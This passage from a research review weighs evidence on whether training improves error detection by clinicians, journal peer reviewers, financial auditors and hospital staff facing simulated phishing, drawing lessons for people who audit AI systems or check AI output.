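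The researchers also had panels of five doctors judge whether the changes were improvements, comparing the old and new treatments without knowing which was which. In 13 of the 23 cases, at least three reviewers thought the new treatment was better. The paper is inconsistent about the rest. The text reports five cases in which most reviewers preferred the old treatment, but the list of votes, as labelled, shows only one, along with five in which most saw no difference. Reviewers agreed with one another only slightly more often than expected by chance, so their judgments are an uncertain guide to which treatment was better.

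A typical search took 42 minutes. That comes to about four hours of a specialist's time for each changed treatment, and about seven hours for each change that most reviewers thought was an improvement. Lucas and colleagues did not recommend their procedure for everyday use.

The choice of measure makes a large difference. By the Chicago researchers' definition, 86% of patients were receiving evidence-based treatment before the search and 87% afterwards. Most of the changes replaced one defensible treatment with another that suited the patient better. Straus and colleagues counted only treatments that trials had proved beneficial. On a similar count, the Chicago figure rises from 51% to 53%, far less than the 13-point rise at the district hospital.

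That gap might mean that teaching adds something that supplied evidence does not. It may also be that the Chicago doctors had less room to improve, because their hospital had promoted evidence-based medicine for years and they could already search the main databases. Although the researchers taught nothing, the doctors already had some skill in judging evidence, so the study does not show that supplied evidence helps people who have never learned to judge it.

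The study also had no control group and relied on what physicians said they had done or would do. Some may have agreed to a change out of politeness to the colleague who had done the search. Lucas and colleagues expected the opposite bias, because experienced doctors do not readily admit that their first choice was inferior.

### The case for pre-appraised evidence

Guyatt, Meade and colleagues (2000), in *Practitioners of evidence based care*, had already argued that training alone would not be enough. Their doubts are somewhat more credible because they had been among the strongest advocates of training. They taught at McMaster University in Canada, where the internal medicine residency programme aimed to teach every trainee to find, appraise and apply original research.

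After a decade, Guyatt and colleagues saw two obstacles. Some trainees had no interest in becoming expert appraisers, and those who did become expert often lacked the time to use the skill. The researchers called these observations unsystematic, but they also cited a survey of British general practitioners in which 72% often used summaries written by others and 95% thought that learning the skills was not the best way to move towards evidence-based medicine.

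That survey was *General practitioners' perceptions of the route to evidence based medicine* (1998), by McColl, Smith and colleagues. Its 302 respondents mostly welcomed evidence-based medicine and named lack of personal time as the main barrier. Only 20% had access to Medline or a similar database at their surgery. Access is much better now, but a busy doctor still has little time to read a trial's methods. *Creating knowledge management skills in primary care* describes former trainees who had enjoyed their journal club and later spoke fondly of "the days when we had time to read journals."

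Guyatt and colleagues proposed dividing the labour as a remedy. Specialists would filter research for validity and publish summaries of what passed, called pre-appraised evidence. Most clinicians would become "evidence users," able to find and act on these summaries. A smaller number would still learn to work from original studies, though even they would often rely on summaries.

Barton (2001) made the same case more bluntly, writing that the original idea that each clinician would search for and appraise evidence alone had "proved too difficult" alongside other work. Barton edited *Clinical Evidence*, one of the available summaries, and so had a stake in the conclusion.

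Summaries alone do not change practice either. Guyatt and colleagues thought that habit, local custom and drug marketing often influence doctors more than evidence does, so they also recommended methods that act directly on behaviour, such as computer reminders, conversations with an expert and feedback on a doctor's own performance. Dijkstra, Wensing and colleagues later pooled 53 controlled studies of efforts to get hospital staff to follow clinical guidelines and found a combined odds ratio of 2.13. An effect of that size would raise adherence from 50% to 68%. Reminders and feedback were among the stronger methods. The rise that Straus and colleagues observed corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.7. This rough comparison suggests that hospitals can achieve changes of this size without making every doctor an expert appraiser.

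### What users of summaries still need to know

A doctor who cannot appraise anything has to trust whoever wrote the summary. Guyatt and colleagues accepted this objection and gave two reasons to keep teaching appraisal to a high level. Some people try to change what doctors prescribe in order to sell a drug or save money, and a skilled doctor can check their claims against the research. Some questions also have no summary yet.

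The *Sicily statement on evidence-based practice* (2005) says that all practitioners should understand the principles, follow evidence-based policies and take a critical attitude to evidence and to their own practice. It sets a higher standard for teachers, leaders and those who commission services, who need the fuller appraisal skills that come from advanced training and regular use.

In later lecture slides, Guyatt went further and said that critical appraisal is not a core skill for practising clinicians. He said the McMaster programme had failed in its initial goal, because most graduates would never have sophisticated appraisal skills and none would have time to use them. The slides, which also disclose consulting work for the summary service UpToDate, shift the teaching towards reading summaries well, so that clinicians know how large a treatment's effect is, how certain the evidence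 is and whether it applies to the patient. Even this may be demanding. The slides cite a survey of 531 clinicians in eight countries as evidence that clinicians do not understand research results.

The Chicago study supports this emphasis on applicability. When physicians rejected an alternative, it was most often because it did not suit the patient, which the writer of a summary could not have known. Someone who checks an AI system's answer against a reliable reference has a similar task. The reference may show whether a statement is true in general, but the checker still has to decide whether it fits the case.

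The Karolinska programme taught doctors to use summaries in this way. Its recommended search began with the Cochrane Library and ended with Medline. Teachers trained 104 doctors, who were then supposed to train their colleagues. The researchers could match questionnaires from before and after for only 174 people, about 7% of the hospital's doctors. The share of correct answers on the knowledge test rose from 52% to 71%. Nearly all of the gain came from fewer "don't know" answers, while the share of wrong answers fell only from 17% to 16%.

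The large reported shift towards pre-appraised sources should also be interpreted cautiously, because the first questionnaire asked doctors what they used to solve clinical problems, while the second asked what they thought they would use. Each participant also had to write a short report on a question from their own practice. Some of these reports led departments to update their guidelines, but the researchers did not measure how many patients received different care as a result.

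### From better treatment to better health

None of the 23 studies that Coomarasamy and Khan reviewed measured patients' health. Straus and colleagues measured treatments, and Lucas and colleagues asked reviewers which treatment was better. Fei and colleagues' trial on high blood pressure and the 2021 overview's projects on pressure ulcers and infections came closer to measuring patients' health, but none was randomized.

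Direct evidence is scarce because detecting an effect on complications would require very large studies. Suppose that 13 more patients in every 100 receive a proven therapy, as in the district hospital, and that doctors must treat 20 patients to prevent one serious complication. This would prevent about 0.65 complications per 100 patients. If 10% of patients would otherwise have had a complication, researchers would need more than 30,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas Straus and colleagues had 483 patients in total.

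Patients could still plausibly benefit, because trials have shown that the therapies work. That reasoning is weaker for Lucas and colleagues' results, where many changes depended on judgement and the reviewers often disagreed.

### Separating the lesson from the supply

In both hospital studies, the doctors whose treatment decisions changed had easy access to new evidence. In Chicago, they attributed particular changes to pages that a colleague had just given them. At the district hospital, treatment changed after doctors received both lessons and electronic resources. Most of the integrated teaching also produced answers about current patients. None of these studies shows a change in treatment among doctors who had learned to appraise research but had no new source of evidence.

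A trial could separate the effects of teaching and electronic resources by randomly assigning hospital wards to one, the other, both or neither. It would have to assign whole wards, because doctors who work together share what they learn. Following all the wards over the same months would help distinguish these effects from changes in the patients or in medicine generally. If wards with resources alone did as well as wards with both, the teaching would have added nothing measurable.

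Teaching and resources might also work only in combination. Doctors get little use from a database if they cannot phrase a question, and they still have to find a study before they can appraise it. In that case, it would make no sense to divide the gain between them. A hospital that wants to repeat Straus and colleagues' result therefore has reason to pay for both. If it can afford only one, the evidence of changes in treatment is somewhat stronger for giving doctors research on the patient they are treating than for teaching them appraisal.

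## Training journal reviewers and financial auditors to find errors

The hospital studies recorded which treatments patients received, but no one counted the flaws that doctors found or missed in the research they read. Researchers have counted them for peer reviewers, the experts who assess manuscripts for journals before publication. Finding faults is a large part of a reviewer's job, and medical journals commonly allow two weeks for it. Looking for errors is also part of the job for financial auditors, who examine companies' accounts.

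Journal reviewers and financial auditors know that the work they check may contain errors, which a claims handler reading an AI summary may forget. The two professions are therefore a closer match for AI auditors, who examine a system separately from its daily use, for example for a regulator or a customer.

### The BMJ trial

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports the largest randomized trial of reviewer training, run at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The trial assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training. Both kinds of training covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomized trial. Every reviewer was to assess the same three manuscripts, one before the training and two after it, at intervals of four to six months.

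*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) later analysed the errors in the same trial in more detail. The trial involved 607 reviewers, and each manuscript contained nine major and five minor seeded errors of method. Before training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors, with no notable difference between the groups. The average across all groups rose to 2.71 for the second manuscript and 3.0 for the third. This rise is weak evidence of any effect of training, because the averages mix trained and untrained reviewers and some manuscripts may have been harder than others.

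Comparing trained reviewers with untrained ones is more useful. Cochrane's 2023 review *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 errors and untrained ones found 2.7.

| Test | Reviewers | Major errors found, of 9 | Detection rate | Major errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | All groups | 2.58 | 29% | 6.42 |
| First manuscript after training | Two trained groups | 3.14 and 2.96 | 35% and 33% | 5.86 and 6.04 |
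| First manuscript after training | Untrained | 2.13 | 24% | 6.87 |
| Cochrane analysis | Trained | 3.25 | 36% | 5.75 |
| Cochrane analysis | Untrained | 2.7 | 30% | 6.3 |

In the Cochrane analysis, training helped reviewers find an average of 0.55 more of the nine major errors in a paper (95% interval 0.20 to 0.90), which raised detection by between 2 and 10 percentage points. Trained reviewers still did not report nearly six of the nine errors.

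Reports conflict on whether the gain lasted. Schroter and colleagues wrote that a benefit was no longer evident six months after the training. But Cochrane's figures probably come from that same final test. They average about 3.1 errors, close to the 3.0 that reviewers found in the third manuscript. They also cover 418 reviewers, which was the smallest number to assess any of the three manuscripts, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a paper critical of peer review. If the figures do come from that test, trained reviewers were still ahead after six months, although their lead had shrunk from about 0.9 errors to 0.55. Cochrane's team combined the two trained groups, which makes a small difference easier to detect and may explain the conflict. Nearly a third of the reviewers had dropped out by the final test, so neither conclusion is secure.

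Training did not change how long reviewers spent on a manuscript, but it made them more likely to recommend rejection. In the two trained groups, 92% and 84% recommended it, compared with 76% of the untrained group. Rejection was reasonable for every manuscript, since each had nine major errors. Because the trial included no sound manuscripts, it can't show how far training simply made reviewers harsher. Identifying a specific inserted error takes more than general suspicion, but a reviewer who lists more complaints will include more of the real errors by chance.

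### Which errors reviewers missed

Reviewers caught biased randomization, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments, more often than any other error in all three manuscripts. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Schroter and colleagues wrote that editors should not expect reviewers to catch errors about a study's context in particular. A plausible reason for the difference is that biased randomization breaks a rule found in textbooks on trials, whereas judging a study's context takes knowledge from outside the manuscript.

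Reviewers may also have noticed more errors than they wrote down, since someone who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to list others. This can't explain most of the missed errors, though, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did.

In *Keep calm and carry on*, reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors at baseline, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If all reviewers had been equally likely to find each error, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.4. The remaining variation suggests that reviewers differed in ability or effort with a standard deviation of around 1.3 errors, more than twice the 0.55 errors that training added. An editor might therefore gain more by picking a good reviewer than by training an average one.

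Adding a reviewer should also help. If two untrained reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of finding an error, together they would find 51% of errors. Real reviewers would do somewhat worse, because they tend to notice the same conspicuous faults. But the pair would still find more than one trained reviewer, who finds 36%, unless their findings overlapped a great deal.

### Other training for reviewers

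Cochrane's review covered ten randomized trials, eight with journal reviewers and two with people who assess grant applications. The training included workshops, mentoring, videos and written feedback. In the BMJ trial, training raised the judged quality of reviews by 0.13 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.33). Five smaller trials, with 258 reviewers in total, measured the change in quality over time, and their combined estimate was −0.15 (−0.39 to 0.10). Cochrane's team concluded that training may lead to little or no improvement, and had low confidence in most of the evidence. Small gains are possible, but the intervals make large ones unlikely.

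All ten trials may have tested too little training. *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality* (Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a much longer course for doctoral students in Berlin, which lasted about 18 weeks and included 12 hours of lectures and 12 hours of workshops. In each workshop, four or five students and an experienced mentor reviewed a manuscript that the *BMJ* was considering. Each student also reviewed one manuscript alone before the course and a different one immediately after it. Two *BMJ* editors scored these reviews from 1 to 5 without knowing which came first.

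The average score rose from 3.47 to 3.83. Of the 78 students with both scores, 46 improved, 18 stayed the same and 14 did worse. Rohmann and colleagues call the improvement editorially significant, which they define as a rise of at least 0.4 points. The median rise was 0.5, but the average rise of 0.36 fell short of that threshold. The study had no untrained group, so some of the gain may have come from other courses or from the students' own research. After the course, 6% of the students received the top score from the editor handling the manuscript, compared with 30% of the journal's actual reviewers.

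For comparison, the self-taught package in the BMJ trial raised a similar quality score by 0.29 points over the untrained group. The participants and scales differed, but a semester of mentored practice did not produce a gain of clearly different size. Rohmann and colleagues did not plant errors for the students to find or test the students again later. Their course may have taught students to find more faults, or to write up the faults they found in a way editors like.

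### Why a checklist reminder can fail

Emailing reviewers a reminder costs far less than giving them a course. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (2023) describes two randomized trials of such emails with seven medical journals. Published guidelines list the details that readers of a clinical trial need, such as its main outcome, its planned size and how the researchers concealed the next patient's assignment, but many articles omit some of them. For half the manuscripts, the journal sent reviewers an extra email that briefly explained the ten most important and poorly reported items and asked them to request any that were missing. Speich, Mann and colleagues, who ran the trials, then checked the published articles.

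Among 243 reports of trial results, articles in the reminder group adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items, compared with 66.6% in the control group. Among 178 trial protocols, which set out a trial's plan, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Cochrane's team combined the two sets of results and found a difference of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.06.

Without the reminder, about 33% of the items were missing from the reports of results. A gain of 2.7 percentage points would close roughly one in twelve of these gaps, and a gain of 8 points, the top of the interval, would close about one in four. Protocols had more room for improvement, but the estimated gain there would close only around one gap in a hundred.

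The email could have failed at several points. A reviewer had to notice it among other messages and be willing to do ten more checks without pay. The reviewer then had to recognize inadequate reporting, and Speich and colleagues point out that reviewers are not necessarily more experienced with the guidelines than the people who wrote the manuscript. Finally, the author had to make the change, and reviewers may well have asked for missing items that authors never supplied. The trials measured only the published article, so they cannot show which step failed. Late delivery explains very little, since only one manuscript had all its reviews finished before the email went out.

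Asking authors to complete the checklist has a similar weakness. *Enhancing reporting through structure* notes that editors and reviewers often overlook the completed forms.

Journals have had better results when they assigned the check to a particular person. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) pooled randomized trials of several remedies. Training did not improve reviews and checklists did not improve the final manuscripts, but adding a statistical reviewer improved the manuscripts by 0.58 standard deviations (interval 0.19 to 0.98). That estimate comes from two trials at one journal with about a hundred manuscripts in total, and the scale measures how clearly and fully authors described their research, not whether the research was sound.

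Speich and colleagues likewise recommend hiring an expert to check manuscripts against the reporting guidelines, and cite two trials in which this led to a strong improvement. However, one of them, *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), randomized only 24 manuscripts. Bruce and colleagues had counted the other among their checklist trials, which showed no improvement when pooled. In that trial a senior statistician applied the checklist, so the improvement could have come from the list or from the statistician's expertise.

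Checkers may not need to be senior. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a study in which early-career researchers received training and an online tool that took them through nine parts of a trial report. Across 119 manuscripts, they detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual reviewers had. The study can't separate the effect of the training from that of the tool. The comparison also favours the early-career researchers, because they had to judge all nine parts, while the usual reviewers could choose what to comment on.

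### Teaching auditors to explain an anomaly

Financial auditors are supposed to exercise professional scepticism, a questioning attitude towards the evidence a client gives them. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) found few studies of how training could develop it, and most research on scepticism covers auditors or companies in the United States.

Auditors routinely compare a company's figures with what they expect and investigate surprises, and junior staff do much of this work less well than partners and managers. In one of the more promising experiments, reported in *Training auditors to perform analytical procedures using metacognitive skills*, Plumlee, Rixom and Rosman (2015) trained junior auditors to think in two stages. They first generated possible explanations for an unusual figure, and only then evaluated them and eliminated those that were not feasible.

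Suppose a shop's profit margin has jumped from 30% to 36%, and the owner says that customers have switched to more expensive goods. An auditor may only look for signs that the owner is right. An auditor using the two-stage method first lists other possible explanations, such as invented sales, unrecorded supplier bills or an inflated year-end stock count. Sales records show the same mix of goods as before, which rules out the owner's explanation. Bank receipts match the recorded sales, and suppliers' statements match the recorded bills, so an inflated stock count is the most likely remaining explanation.

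Plumlee and colleagues compared auditors trained in both stages, auditors trained only in the first, and an untrained group. Training in the first stage, generating explanations, led auditors to produce more and better explanations. Auditors trained in both stages produced better explanations still, and were more likely to think of the correct one and choose it. The researchers supplied the anomaly, so the experiment did not test whether the same auditors would notice one in a client's books. It also did not test whether they would use the method months later without a prompt.

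### Prompts, suspicion and accuracy

After their US regulator, the PCAOB, raised concerns about scepticism, some large audit firms used a questionnaire to measure scepticism as a personality trait in their staff. They then told staff their scores and urged those with low scores to be more sceptical. Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey tested these two steps separately in *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms’ Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback*. A week after completing the questionnaire, participants examined two simulated cases in which a customer's account of what it owed differed from the company's books. Such a difference may arise because a payment is still in the post or because the sale never took place.

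The full practice, which told participants their questionnaire scores and prompted them to be more sceptical, led them to take more sceptical actions and judge more accurately. Telling them their scores increased sceptical actions but did not improve accuracy. The prompt improved accuracy without increasing the number of actions. The questionnaire scores did not predict how sceptically participants behaved.

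This is unusually direct evidence that training can make people more suspicious without making them better at telling flawed work from sound work. It also complicates the idea that telling people to be careful only makes them warier, since a plain instruction improved their judgement here. However, the follow-up test involved only two cases a week later, which is very different from working through an audit season.

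*Improving Experienced Auditors’ Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* (Hobson, Mayew and colleagues, 2017) also found that an instruction helped, this time among auditors with an average of 24 years' experience. Thirty-one auditors each judged four companies from financial statements and a few minutes of a chief executive answering analysts' questions. The auditors knew that about half the companies had later restated their results in connection with fraud, an investigation or a lawsuit. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the auditors that people who lie often feel uneasy and that this unease can help reveal deception, but did not explain how to recognize the unease.

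Without the instruction, the auditors identified 43% of the fraudulent companies, no better than chance. With it, they identified 70%. Their accuracy on honest companies fell from 83% to 72%, which could easily be chance. Taken at face value, these changes mean the auditors became warier and also somewhat better at telling fraudulent companies from honest ones, with d′ rising from about 0.78 to 1.11. But with only about 30 judgements in each condition, the standard error of that rise is about 0.5, so we can't conclude from these figures that they got better at telling the companies apart.

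The auditors' notes are better evidence. Auditors who had received the instruction wrote more about suspicious points when the company was fraudulent, but not when it was honest. They also marked the sentences about the fraud more accurately. But they made their judgements straight after reading the instruction, so it served as a temporary aid, and Hobson and colleagues did not test whether anyone remembered it later. False alarms would also matter more in practice, because fraud is much rarer there than in the experiment.

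Other attempts at training have failed. Hobson and colleagues cite an experiment in which training did not improve senior accountants' ability to detect deception in simulated interviews. They also cite two studies in which fewer than half of audit partners found fraud that researchers had planted in case materials.

They argue that auditors have this weakness because experience teaches them to avoid false alarms. An auditor who suspects fraud has to do more work on a fixed budget and may have an unpleasant conversation with the client, who pays for the audit. Supervisors give lower ratings to staff who investigate a suspicion, and an auditor who reports fraud loses the client about half the time. Auditors therefore learn to explain away warning signs, partly without realizing it. A course on scepticism would have to counteract what they learn on the job every week.

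### Applying this to AI audits

Some of an AI auditor's work closely resembles peer review. The auditor reads a developer's report on how it trained and tested a system and looks for faults in the method, such as test cases that were also in the training data. For this work, the BMJ trial suggests that a short course would raise the detection rate by a few percentage points, that some of the gain would fade within months, and that most major faults would still be missed. The size of the gain is a better guide than the detection rate itself, which depends on how well hidden the errors are. An invented citation, for example, is easier to check than a subtle flaw in a trial's design.

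The comparison between journal reviewers and AI auditors is weaker when the auditor can run the system. A reviewer who suspects biased randomization can only reread the manuscript and ask the authors. An auditor who suspects that a recruitment tool favours men can submit the same 500 applications twice, changing only the names, and compare the results. This test can find a fault that no document describes. Detection rates of 30% or 36% may therefore greatly understate what auditors with good access can find. Auditors who receive only documents have the same limits as reviewers.

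Even with access, an auditor can miss a fault. If a system fails once in every thousand uses, an auditor needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and must then recognize it as a failure. The auditor also has to think of the right test. Much as reviewers struggle with the context of a study, auditors can overlook the setting in which a system will be used. A diagnostic tool can pass every test on adult patients and still be unsafe on a children's ward, and the auditor will find that problem only by asking where the hospital plans to use it.

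The method that Plumlee and colleagues taught may suit AI auditors even better than accountants, who usually have to rule out explanations with whatever records exist. An AI auditor can often produce the missing evidence in an afternoon. For example, if a hospital's tool for predicting infections becomes less accurate, the developer may have updated the model, the laboratory may have changed its units, or the hospital may have started admitting a different mix of patients. An auditor with access can run the old version on the new data, convert the units back, or compare similar patients from before and after the decline. In both fields, the method can only be used after someone has noticed an anomaly.

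The trials of reminders suggest that sending every auditor a longer checklist would achieve little. An organization would do better to make one qualified person responsible for a particular check, such as whether test data leaked into training, and let that person delay approval until the developer responds. If the budget allows, two auditors working separately should find more errors than one auditor with an extra half-day of training.

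If developers choose and pay their own auditors, those auditors will also face the pressures that Hobson and colleagues describe, and they will have reason not to raise suspicions that would delay a launch. Journal reviewers have no such client, yet they missed most of the major errors, so making auditors independent would remove only one obstacle.

AI auditors could get faster feedback in training than journal reviewers or financial auditors do. Journal reviewers seldom find out what they missed, and a financial auditor may wait years for a fraud to surface. An AI developer can make several copies of a system, plant known faults in some and leave others unchanged. Auditors who practised on these copies could learn within days which faults they had overlooked and which they had imagined. Researchers could use the same copies to measure both detection and false alarm rates, which the BMJ trial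 could not do.

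## Phishing training for hospital staff

Hospital staff going through their email, like most people who use AI at work, are trying to get something done rather than looking for errors as journal reviewers and financial auditors do. Some of those emails are phishing, in which criminals pose as a colleague, a supplier or the IT department to get the reader to click a link, open a file or enter a password. Many employers train staff to recognize phishing and then send them harmless imitations to see who clicks.

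These imitation phishing emails test transfer in the demanding sense. Each email is new to its reader and arrives unmarked in an ordinary inbox, often weeks or months after the training. Software records each click, so researchers don't have to rely on people's own accounts of how careful they are. Researchers also know exactly which emails are bad, as they do with errors planted in manuscripts for journal reviewers. By contrast, the trials of appraisal teaching rarely observed anyone at work, and the two hospital studies that recorded treatment decisions had no control group.

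*Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* covers more than 2.9 million simulated emails at six institutions, with a median click rate of 16.7%. Employees had lower odds of clicking after repeated campaigns. They may have learned something, but the same pattern would appear if the later emails were less convincing. A control group would help distinguish these explanations.

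### The San Diego trial

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomized trial that avoids this problem. UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California, sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email a month for eight months of 2023, using ten different emails in total. Anyone who clicked the link failed the test.

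The hospital randomly assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950. In four of them, a click led to a training page. One group saw general tips and another a question-and-answer exercise. The other two saw versions of these that pointed out the particular warning signs in the email they had just clicked. In the control group, a click led to an error page that did not mention phishing. Employees who did not click saw no page. The hospital also sent the emails in four different orders within each group, so that an easy or difficult month would not favour one kind of training.

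Separately, every employee had to take an online security course each year. Due dates depended on when people had joined, so in any month some had just finished the course and others had taken it almost a year before. Having taken the course recently made no detectable difference. For each additional 30 days since the course, the odds of clicking were multiplied by 0.998 (interval 0.996 to 1.000), so if anything, people who had taken it longer ago did very slightly better.

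Because the course was compulsory, there was no untrained group for comparison. The result could mean that the course did nothing, or that its benefit lasted all year without fading. The second explanation is hard to believe, because people forget much of what they learn about phishing within months.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested compulsory courses more directly, at an American financial technology firm. They randomly assigned staff to video lectures, the same lectures followed by interactive exercises, or no training until the study was over. Each of the 12,511 employees who completed the study then received one simulated phishing email within three months. The click rate was 10.5% among those who had taken a course and 9.8% among those who had not. The firm allowed a control group of only 462 people, so this difference is uncertain by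 nearly three percentage points either way. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a small one.

### A small effect beside large differences between emails

Ho and colleagues found that the lessons that followed a failed test in San Diego reduced clicking. Employees in the four training groups had 9.5% lower odds of clicking than the control group, with an interval from 5% to about 14%. Their failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average.

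| Subject of the email | Control group, share who clicked | Training groups, average share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook account reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Shared Microsoft document | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Shared medical document | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.6% |
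| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. Trained staff were about 27 times as likely to click on the email about vacation policy as on the one about a login problem, and they did no better than untrained staff on the vacation email. Rozema and Davis found a similar pattern using a standard difficulty scale based on how many warning signs an email contains and how well it fits the recipient's work. Click rates rose from 7.0% for easy emails to 15.0% for hard ones. An employer could therefore report a falling click rate just by sending easier tests.

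Studies that follow one workforce over time call for caution. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that continuous simulations with immediate feedback cut susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months, but results in that organization also varied with hiring and holidays. New employees made up less than 10% of the workforce during onboarding periods but accounted for about 25% of successful phishing. The researchers acknowledge that random allocation and month-by-month modelling did not fully remove these effects.

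In the San Diego study, Ho and colleagues counted only clicks on fake emails, so they could not tell whether trained staff were more likely to ignore genuine ones. Some people in the control group may have guessed from the error page that they had clicked on something suspicious, which would make the training look slightly less useful than it was.

### Few people saw a lesson, and fewer finished it

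A lesson shown only after a mistake reaches only the people who make one. In a typical campaign, about 10% of employees clicked, and the other 90% were taught nothing. Passing one test was weak evidence that an employee would pass the next. By the end of the eight months, 56% of employees had failed at least once, including hundreds who had passed the first seven tests and failed the eighth.

Over half of all visits to a lesson page ended within ten seconds. Between 37% and 51% of visits, depending on the kind of page, lasted zero seconds, though software that blocks scripts may account for some of these. Employees completed 24% of the lessons, which meant clicking a button at the end. In a typical campaign, therefore, about one employee in forty completed a lesson. Fatigue does not seem to explain the low completion rate, since employees completed 23% of their first lessons and 24% of later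 ones.

The average effect of 1.7 points partly reflects this limited reach, because the training groups included people who had never clicked and so had never seen a lesson. The share of staff who had failed at least once grew from about 10% after the first month to 56% after the last. If it grew evenly, about 30% of staff on average had already failed when each later email arrived. If only they benefited, the average effect on them would be nearly six percentage points. This rough estimate suggests that seeing the page helped. Because three-quarters of the lessons went unfinished, much of the benefit probably came from people finding out they had just failed a test.

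### Does finishing the lesson help?

Employees who had completed at least one interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than employees who had received such lessons but completed none. Ho and colleagues treat this figure cautiously because employees chose whether to finish the lessons.

Suppose 100 people fail a phishing test, and 20 of them are unusually careful. The careful ones would click on 8% of future phishing emails and the others on 12%, with or without a training exercise. If the careful 20 are the ones who finish the exercise, they will later fail a third less often than the other 80 through self-selection alone.

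Ho and colleagues argue that finishing a lesson is not merely a sign of a careful person. If it were, people who finished the pages of written tips should also have done better later, and they did not. Their odds of failing were 6% higher, a difference that could easily be chance. But finishing the exercise may be a better sign of carefulness than finishing the tips, because the exercise requires an answer to every question, while someone can reach the end of a page of tips by scrolling.

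The trial at the financial technology firm is a useful check on the San Diego result because its analysis included only people who had completed the assigned training. Of the roughly 6,000 people who took lectures with interactive exercises, 10.4% clicked, compared with 10.6% of the roughly 6,000 who took lectures alone. A 19% reduction would have been about two percentage points, which should have been detectable in groups this large. The comparison is inexact because the firm gave its exercises before the test rather than just after a mistake, but it still makes self-selection a more likely explanation for much of the San Diego result.

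Differences between people also explain much of the repeat clicking. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 simulated phishing campaigns among 19,341 university employees. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not clicked. Once the researchers allowed for stable differences between employees and for their earlier behaviour, the gap shrank from nearly 11 percentage points to between 1.4 and 7.1.

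In that study, employees who engaged with the training page were more likely to click again than those who dismissed it, the opposite of the result for interactive lessons in San Diego. Hydari and colleagues suggest that mistakes without consequences may embolden people. Repeat clicking largely disappeared after pages that appealed to emotion, explained mental shortcuts, or urged people to report suspicious emails. But the university showed a page to everyone who clicked, so the study does not show how any of them compares with no training.

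### Training that backfired, and reminders that worked

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) found that training made employees more likely to fall for phishing. The researchers worked with a large Swiss company that sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half the employees were assigned to see a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password or enabling a program hidden in an attachment. The others saw no such page.

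The group assigned to training committed 2,730 dangerous actions, 27% more than the other group's 2,155. The gap came mainly from people who failed more than once, as one would expect if the training page caused it. In a later survey, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page was a security system that had stopped a real attack. This explanation is tentative because only 151 of the 1,000 people surveyed gave complete answers.

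A short warning on the email itself worked much better. For some employees, the same company added a line above the simulated emails saying that the message looked suspicious. Those employees clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 times in an equally large group that saw no warning, a reduction of 64%. A warning that also listed reasons did about as well. These figures are optimistic because the warnings appeared only on the fake emails, so they were never wrong. A real filter would also flag some genuine messages, and people might learn to ignore its warnings.

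Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, then tried to separate the effect of a lesson's content from that of the reminder that comes with it. They sent three simulated phishing emails within six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Some employees who entered their password immediately saw a training page. Others received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. Employees in a control group were not told if they had failed.

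Among employees who failed at least once, 7.9% of the control group fell for all three emails, compared with 0.7% of those who saw the training page and 1.5% of those who received the warning email. Both differences were statistically significant, but they amount to about ten people in the control group and one or two in each of the other groups. The warning emails prevented people from entering passwords as well as the training did, and were better at preventing clicks. They contained no advice on recognizing phishing, so Lain and colleagues concluded that the benefit came from the reminder, not the lesson. Because every warning email contained both a reminder and a threat, the study can't fully separate their effects.

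Interviews with 25 employees, 20 of whom had failed at least two of the three tests, support the idea that attention is the problem. Almost none of the 25 had read the training page, usually because they lacked time or had already understood that the email was a test. The few who had read it said they already knew the advice, although they had fallen for every email. One described clicking on any link in any email as a way of working. The company also offered some employees chocolates for reporting phishing, but this had no measurable effect.

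The timing of the emails may explain why the two Swiss studies had conflicting results. In the six-week study, the next test came soon after the reminder. In the 15-month study, the tests were much further apart, so any extra alertness could have worn off between them.

### How long the improvement lasts

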